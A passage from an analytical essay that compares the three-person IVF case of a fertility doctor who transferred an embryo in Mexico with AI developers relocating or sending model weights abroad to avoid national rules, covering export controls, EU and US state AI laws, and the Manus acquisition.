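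The Center for Genetics and Society has long blamed Zhang for this. Its *Three-Person IVF* said that his work "has emboldened others" to take the technique to the larger and more lucrative infertility market. The criticism has some merit, because Zhang advertised the technique for age-related infertility before most clinics did, and his company helped to sell the Ukrainian service.

But the market would very probably exist without Zhang. American clinics were already treating infertile women with cytoplasmic transfer in the 1990s, and the Ukrainian doctors had started before they could have read about his patient. The demand is also easy to understand, because fertility treatment works less often as women get older. Liu Xia cites figures from American clinics in 2024 in which 26% of women aged 35 to 37 had a live birth after their first embryo transfer, compared with 8% of those aged 41 to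 42. Zhang probably made the market develop a little sooner and become better known.

Later clinics also work differently. The Kyiv clinic does the whole procedure in one place, and the patient travels there. The Conversation's *The next frontier in reproductive tourism* treats such travel as an unintended effect of differing national laws. Slides from a November 2019 talk hosted by the US National Academies call it "circumvention" tourism and identify clinics that advertised cytoplasmic or nuclear transfer on websites for foreign patients.

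Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, argues that recent studies show the technique can help women with poor eggs and repeated IVF failures, and that American legal barriers harm these patients and the children they might have had. The evidence is too thin to support this. Besides the Greek pilot, there is a 2019 study, also without a control group, whose 30 participants had one live birth between them. Mary Herbert, a reproductive biologist at Monash University in Melbourne who leads a clinical trial involving the technique, told *Nature* that selling an expensive treatment without supporting data was fundamentally wrong.

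### What the licensed British route produced

Britain was much slower. Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three 'Parents'* reported that fewer than five children had been born this way in Britain as of April 2023, eight years after Parliament's vote. By then, the Jordanian couple's son had just turned seven.

Britain's slower route, though, has now produced far more for families with mitochondrial disease than Zhang's case, which gave other doctors seven months of data on one child. The Newcastle team reported in July 2025 that 22 women had undergone the procedure and eight children had been born as a result. The children were between six months and a little over two years old, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published one article on the treatment and another on the children's follow-up examinations.

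The British results also made the technique look less reliable than its supporters had hoped. Doctors found maternal mitochondrial DNA in three of the eight children, at levels that are probably harmless, so parents cannot count on the procedure to remove the mutation completely.

The Greek study produced a more worrying result, because in one of its six children the mother's share of the mitochondrial DNA rose from under 1% in the embryo to between 30% and 60% at birth. The Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* notes that specialists call this reversal. The Greek child did not get a mitochondrial disease from it, because the mother had no harmful mutation to pass on. But almost all the mitochondrial DNA in the Jordanian mother's eggs was mutated, so the same reversal could have raised her son's share of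 mutated DNA to the 60% threshold for Leigh syndrome. Zhang could not have ruled this out when he transferred the embryo.

Mixing two kinds of mitochondrial DNA may carry risks of its own. Liu Xia describes a 2022 study in which mice with such a mixture seemed healthy at birth but later developed heart problems, high blood pressure and muscle wasting. Nobody knows whether this applies to people. If it does, the harm might not show until adulthood. British doctors know who the children in their country are, but commercial clinics may already have produced children whom no one is monitoring.

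Some scientists have followed Britain's approach instead of Zhang's. Herbert's Australian trial, for example, will add to the evidence, unlike the clinics' sales.

### Embryo editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and in 2019 many scientists and campaigners called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. Advocates of a moratorium cited mitochondrial replacement as a warning that doctors justify a technique with a rare, terrible disease and clinics soon sell it for something much more common. The Center made this connection in the full title of its article on Zhang's influence, asking whether three-person IVF leads from "genetic disease to genetic design".

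This is a good account of how uses spread, but a weaker one of Zhang's influence, because so much of the spread began without him. It also doesn't show that a moratorium would work, because clinics in a country that refused to join could carry on as the Ukrainian ones did.

Companies have since begun to look for countries that allow embryo editing. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that Preventive, a San Francisco startup, had been doing so. Its backers include OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive's executives had said privately that a couple with a genetic disease was interested in taking part.

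The rider that blocks mitochondrial replacement also blocks edited embryos, so Preventive did not need Zhang's example to think of going abroad. His case is more useful to the company as a warning that if it edited an embryo in California and shipped it abroad for transfer, the FDA could object on the same grounds as in its letter to Zhang.

Other companies have kept their laboratory work in the United States. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics is testing its method on cells in New York City and wants to prove that embryo editing is safe enough to use. The rider doesn't stop this laboratory research, so the company won't have to choose between waiting for Congress and going abroad until it wants to start a pregnancy.

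## What does the case show about AI developers moving to escape national rules?

Writers on AI governance have rarely, if ever, used Zhang's case. Four web searches and one search of a preprint archive found no text about AI that names him or the birth. So few searches could miss a footnote, but they would probably have found a common comparison. *AI is Like…*, a literature review of metaphors for AI, lists 55 of them, including an alien, a brain and a forklift, and none involves embryos. The review is weak evidence because it collects comparisons for AI itself, not for ways of avoiding the law.

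The people who call the birth a precedent work in bioethics. The Center for Genetics and Society said in response to the news that Zhang's conduct "sets a dangerous precedent", but it was talking about researchers and doctors. The case could also be compared with AI developers moving to escape national rules, but almost no one has done so.

### What AI writers cite instead

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) compared AI to offshore finance, where a trust in one country owns a shell company in a second, which owns a yacht in a third. He imagined a firm that wants to swing a foreign election with AI-written misinformation. A Bermuda holding company would run a model licensed from Ireland in a rented Brazilian data centre, and the profits would go to Guernsey. He also noted that shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules. He reasoned that software owners should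 find this easier, since ships are huge and anyone can track them.

A shipowner can change a ship's registration and keep sailing to the same ports, but this avoids only the rules that depend on registration. The shipping comparison is therefore limited, because the main AI rules depend on other things, such as where a developer sells its model or how much computing it used in training.

Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), an article for the United Nations University, begins with the older example of merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax.

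*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) uses Google Books as an example. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law allowed a fair-use defence. Europeans could still use the service, and EU copyright law did not cover scanning done elsewhere. This is a better precedent for AI than Zhang's case because the product was digital, the strategy held up in court, and customers in the stricter jurisdiction never had to travel.

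*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists regulatory arbitrage as one of four reasons for countries to make rules together. It finds strong benefits in joint rules on model evaluations and on the oversight of companies that rent out computing power.

### The argument for relocation

The claim that AI developers will move to escape national rules needs four premises:

1. Rules on AI differ between countries.
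2. The developer can move the activity that the rules cover.
3. The developer gains more than it loses by moving.
4. The home government cannot stop the move, or will not.

If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the developer has no reason to leave or no way to do it. Zhang's clinic met them fairly well, at least for one patient. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, has more trouble meeting them.

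### How much the rules differ

The rules did differ for Zhang, though by less than his remark about Mexico suggested, as Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano showed.

AI rules also differ between jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, and it adds duties above that threshold (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The nearest American equivalent, an executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, is no longer in force.

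Some American states have made their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to provide safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* leaves open whether state laws like California's will survive federal efforts to override them.

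These differences give most frontier developers little reason to move, because they are already based in the United States. In a summary of their article, Lancieri and colleagues say that American deregulation under President Trump could encourage companies to move their operations there. The gap between rules at home and abroad is also narrower than it was for Zhang. The FDA could not consider an application from him, whereas the two state laws mostly require documents and reports from companies that remain free to build their models.

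### What a developer can move

Zhang moved only a frozen embryo, which is tiny, and left his laboratory where it was.

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are at least as portable as the embryo, but the rest of a frontier developer is less portable. Leicht (2026), in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, calls these companies "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", meaning that their computing power matters more than their offices. He wrote after the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk, and some Europeans suggested in response that the company move to Europe. Anthropic had about a million specialised chips coming online through a single Amazon project, while all the EU's public AI supercomputers together had roughly 57,000. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would not open before 2028.

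Lancieri and colleagues offer a general rule that explains the difference. Moving away from regulation is easy for companies that sell intangible products and hard for those that depend on large physical assets a government can seize. Frontier AI developers sell intangible products but also depend on such assets.

Moving to escape national rules is more plausible for smaller companies. Nussbaum accepted in 2023 that the most effective systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, but he expected models to get smaller and spread to less constrained organisations. A company running a small model on rented machines could move abroad about as easily as Zhang moved the embryo to Mexico.

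### What it gains and loses

Zhang gained a world first and a great deal of publicity, and he lost very little.

A frontier developer would lose much more by moving. Leicht points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to start again on a smaller stock exchange if it moved, while its rival OpenAI went public first. Compliance is cheap by comparison. A first violation of the RAISE Act costs at most $1 million, while Leicht mentions one Anthropic data centre deal worth $50 billion.

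Developers that move are also still bound by rules that depend on where their customers are. The EU's AI Act applies to providers whose systems affect the EU market, wherever the company is based. *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2024) describes a stronger effect, in which companies follow a large market's rules even outside that market. Among other conditions, this requires that companies cannot simply move out of the regulator's reach and cannot easily make a separate product for each market. Josephson put the chance of this effect at about 80% for Californian privacy rules on training data and about 20% for another kind of rule.

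A developer that dislikes European rules can stay where it is and stop serving Europe. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta withheld their latest AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. They find relocation "relatively rare", even among companies that sell digital goods. They use "evasion" for any move to lighter rules by a company that still hopes to serve customers at home, including lawful moves.

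Marwala is more worried. He writes that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to countries with fewer rules, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. He gives no example of a developer that has done so. One of his remedies is to require developers to keep auditable records of how they train and test their models as a condition of selling them. This would work only if developers wanted access to the market enough to comply, and such developers already have less reason to leave.

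The best case for arbitrage concerns copyright. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Lancieri and colleagues say it is unsettled whether that law covers training done outside the EU. Developers may therefore have a reason to train elsewhere and sell in Europe, as Google did with its scanning. They could do this without moving the company.

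A host country could try to offer better terms. Leicht suggests long-term government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, priority access to chipmaking equipment, quick permits for data centres and power plants, and competitive corporate taxes. He also suggests exemptions from copyright and data protection law, so that developers could train models at least as freely as in America. These exemptions resemble what Lancieri and colleagues say Ireland did when it attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and left other EU countries with the costs.

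Leicht does not expect any of this to bring over a whole company soon. He wants a large minority of American developers' computing and business to be in allied democracies, and he advises against a public bid for Anthropic because it would invite retaliation from Washington. He also says a host would want the data centres because it could threaten to switch them off if the developer broke a contract. A developer that accepted would therefore be exposed to pressure from a second government.

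### What the home government can do

The FDA had authority over Zhang's work but used it for little more than writing to him. His case therefore provides evidence about a government's willingness to act, but little about its powers.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026) makes the fullest case that a government would act against a frontier developer. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, argues that a company trying to escape American control would need to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. The president could stop it in two ways:

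- Export rules already cover AI chips, and moving a company's own chips abroad counts as an export. The president can tighten these rules without Congress.
- An emergency powers law lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks this could cover bank transfers and model weights.

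Moving chips secretly would not help a frontier developer, because it would need millions of them. Smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time, according to Redwood. If the developer abandoned its American chips, it would still have trouble buying new ones, because the US government could pressure the manufacturers. Nearly every major international bank also does business in the United States and would have to refuse the company.

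This argument is convincing when a whole company tries to leave against the president's wishes. Its legal basis is less certain, because no president has used these powers on a departing AI developer, and because the threat must come from abroad while the company is American. Redwood answers that officials have interpreted the foreign-threat requirement broadly.

China has provided a real test, though with a smaller company. Manus, which makes an AI agent for multistep tasks, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), it wanted to avoid American scrutiny of investment in Chinese companies, so it was not escaping AI safety rules. Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reported that in January 2026 China's commerce ministry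 said it would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls and technology transfer.

On 27 April, China's planning agency banned Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) expressed doubt that Beijing could block the sale of a company no longer based in China. But by August the ban had forced Manus to cancel the deal and resume operating independently, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Manus had moved its headquarters out of China, but the Chinese government could still stop its sale to Meta.

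Governments can also extend a law after a company finds a gap in it. An American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold in any country.

But a government determined to keep its AI companies from leaving may lack the will to regulate them. Redwood's evidence of political will is mostly about national security and American dominance, and a president could serve both by weakening the rules. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies used the international AI race to press California's governor into vetoing a safety bill in 2024. Companies that can block rules at home have little need to move abroad to escape them.

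### Sending a model's weights abroad

It is easier to imagine a developer moving only part of its work, by training a model in a strict country and sending the weights to a data centre in a lenient one, which runs the model for customers. This is the closest equivalent of Zhang's shipment of an embryo to Guadalajara, which the FDA could object to because it classed the embryo as an unlicensed product. Whether the developer escapes the strict country's law depends on which step that law covers, such as training the model, sending the weights abroad or running the model for customers.

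A developer that offers its model from a lenient country is still subject to the EU's AI Act if it serves Europeans. If it sells only outside the EU, the Act probably doesn't apply, even if the developer trained the model in Europe. It could therefore avoid the Act, but it would have to give up the European market.

The California and New York laws place duties on large developers as companies. Sending a model file abroad does not change the developer's size or who trained the model, so the duties should continue for as long as the developer does business in the state. Neither law is an export control, so the transfer itself would not violate either one.

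China's draft rules come closest to the FDA's position, because they would cover the transfer abroad. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporters may not send banned technologies abroad and need a licence for restricted ones, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. The proposed ban would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts clearer restrictions for Chinese AI companies expanding overseas.

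The draft would still leave Chinese developers ways to reach foreign customers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers putting a restricted model on machines overseas but does not cover giving foreigners access to it through an online interface. A developer could therefore keep the weights in China and sell the service abroad. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

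The authorities might not notice the transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Redwood argues that an illegal transfer would probably be discovered, because a very capable model that appeared without a large training run would look suspicious. The authorities might catch a company that offered the model openly this way, but only after the transfer, and they would not catch someone who used the model quietly.

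Once the weights are abroad, the legal thresholds are little help. Ansari points out that they count the computing used to train a model but not the computing used to run it. An operator could get better results from the exported model without crossing a threshold by letting it reason for longer or try each problem many times.

Rules on sales at home would still bind a frontier developer that moved abroad. A developer that sells to large businesses and governments cannot ignore those rules, because its customers and banks have to obey the law at home. An offshore operator with a harmful model might be as hard to block as foreign gambling sites, which governments have struggled to keep out.

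### Where the comparison breaks down

In some ways, Zhang's case makes moving an AI company look easier than it would be. He needed Mexico for one embryo transfer, whereas a developer would need its host country every day for electricity, chips and permission to operate. Few people in Washington cared whether a fertility doctor did part of his work abroad, but Redwood compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada.

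Other differences make the AI case more worrying. The embryo transfer in Guadalajara led to one child, who will not pass on the donor's mitochondria. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them as often as they like, and no government can recall every copy. A single successful transfer of weights abroad could therefore matter more than a company's failed attempt to leave.

An AI developer's move abroad also puts different people at risk. The Jordanian parents chose the procedure and travelled for it, and any physical harm would fall mainly on their son. A model running in a lenient country can affect people in a strict one who never agreed to use it. The strict country therefore has a much better reason to act than the FDA had with Zhang, but it may have to act before the developer takes the model's weights abroad.
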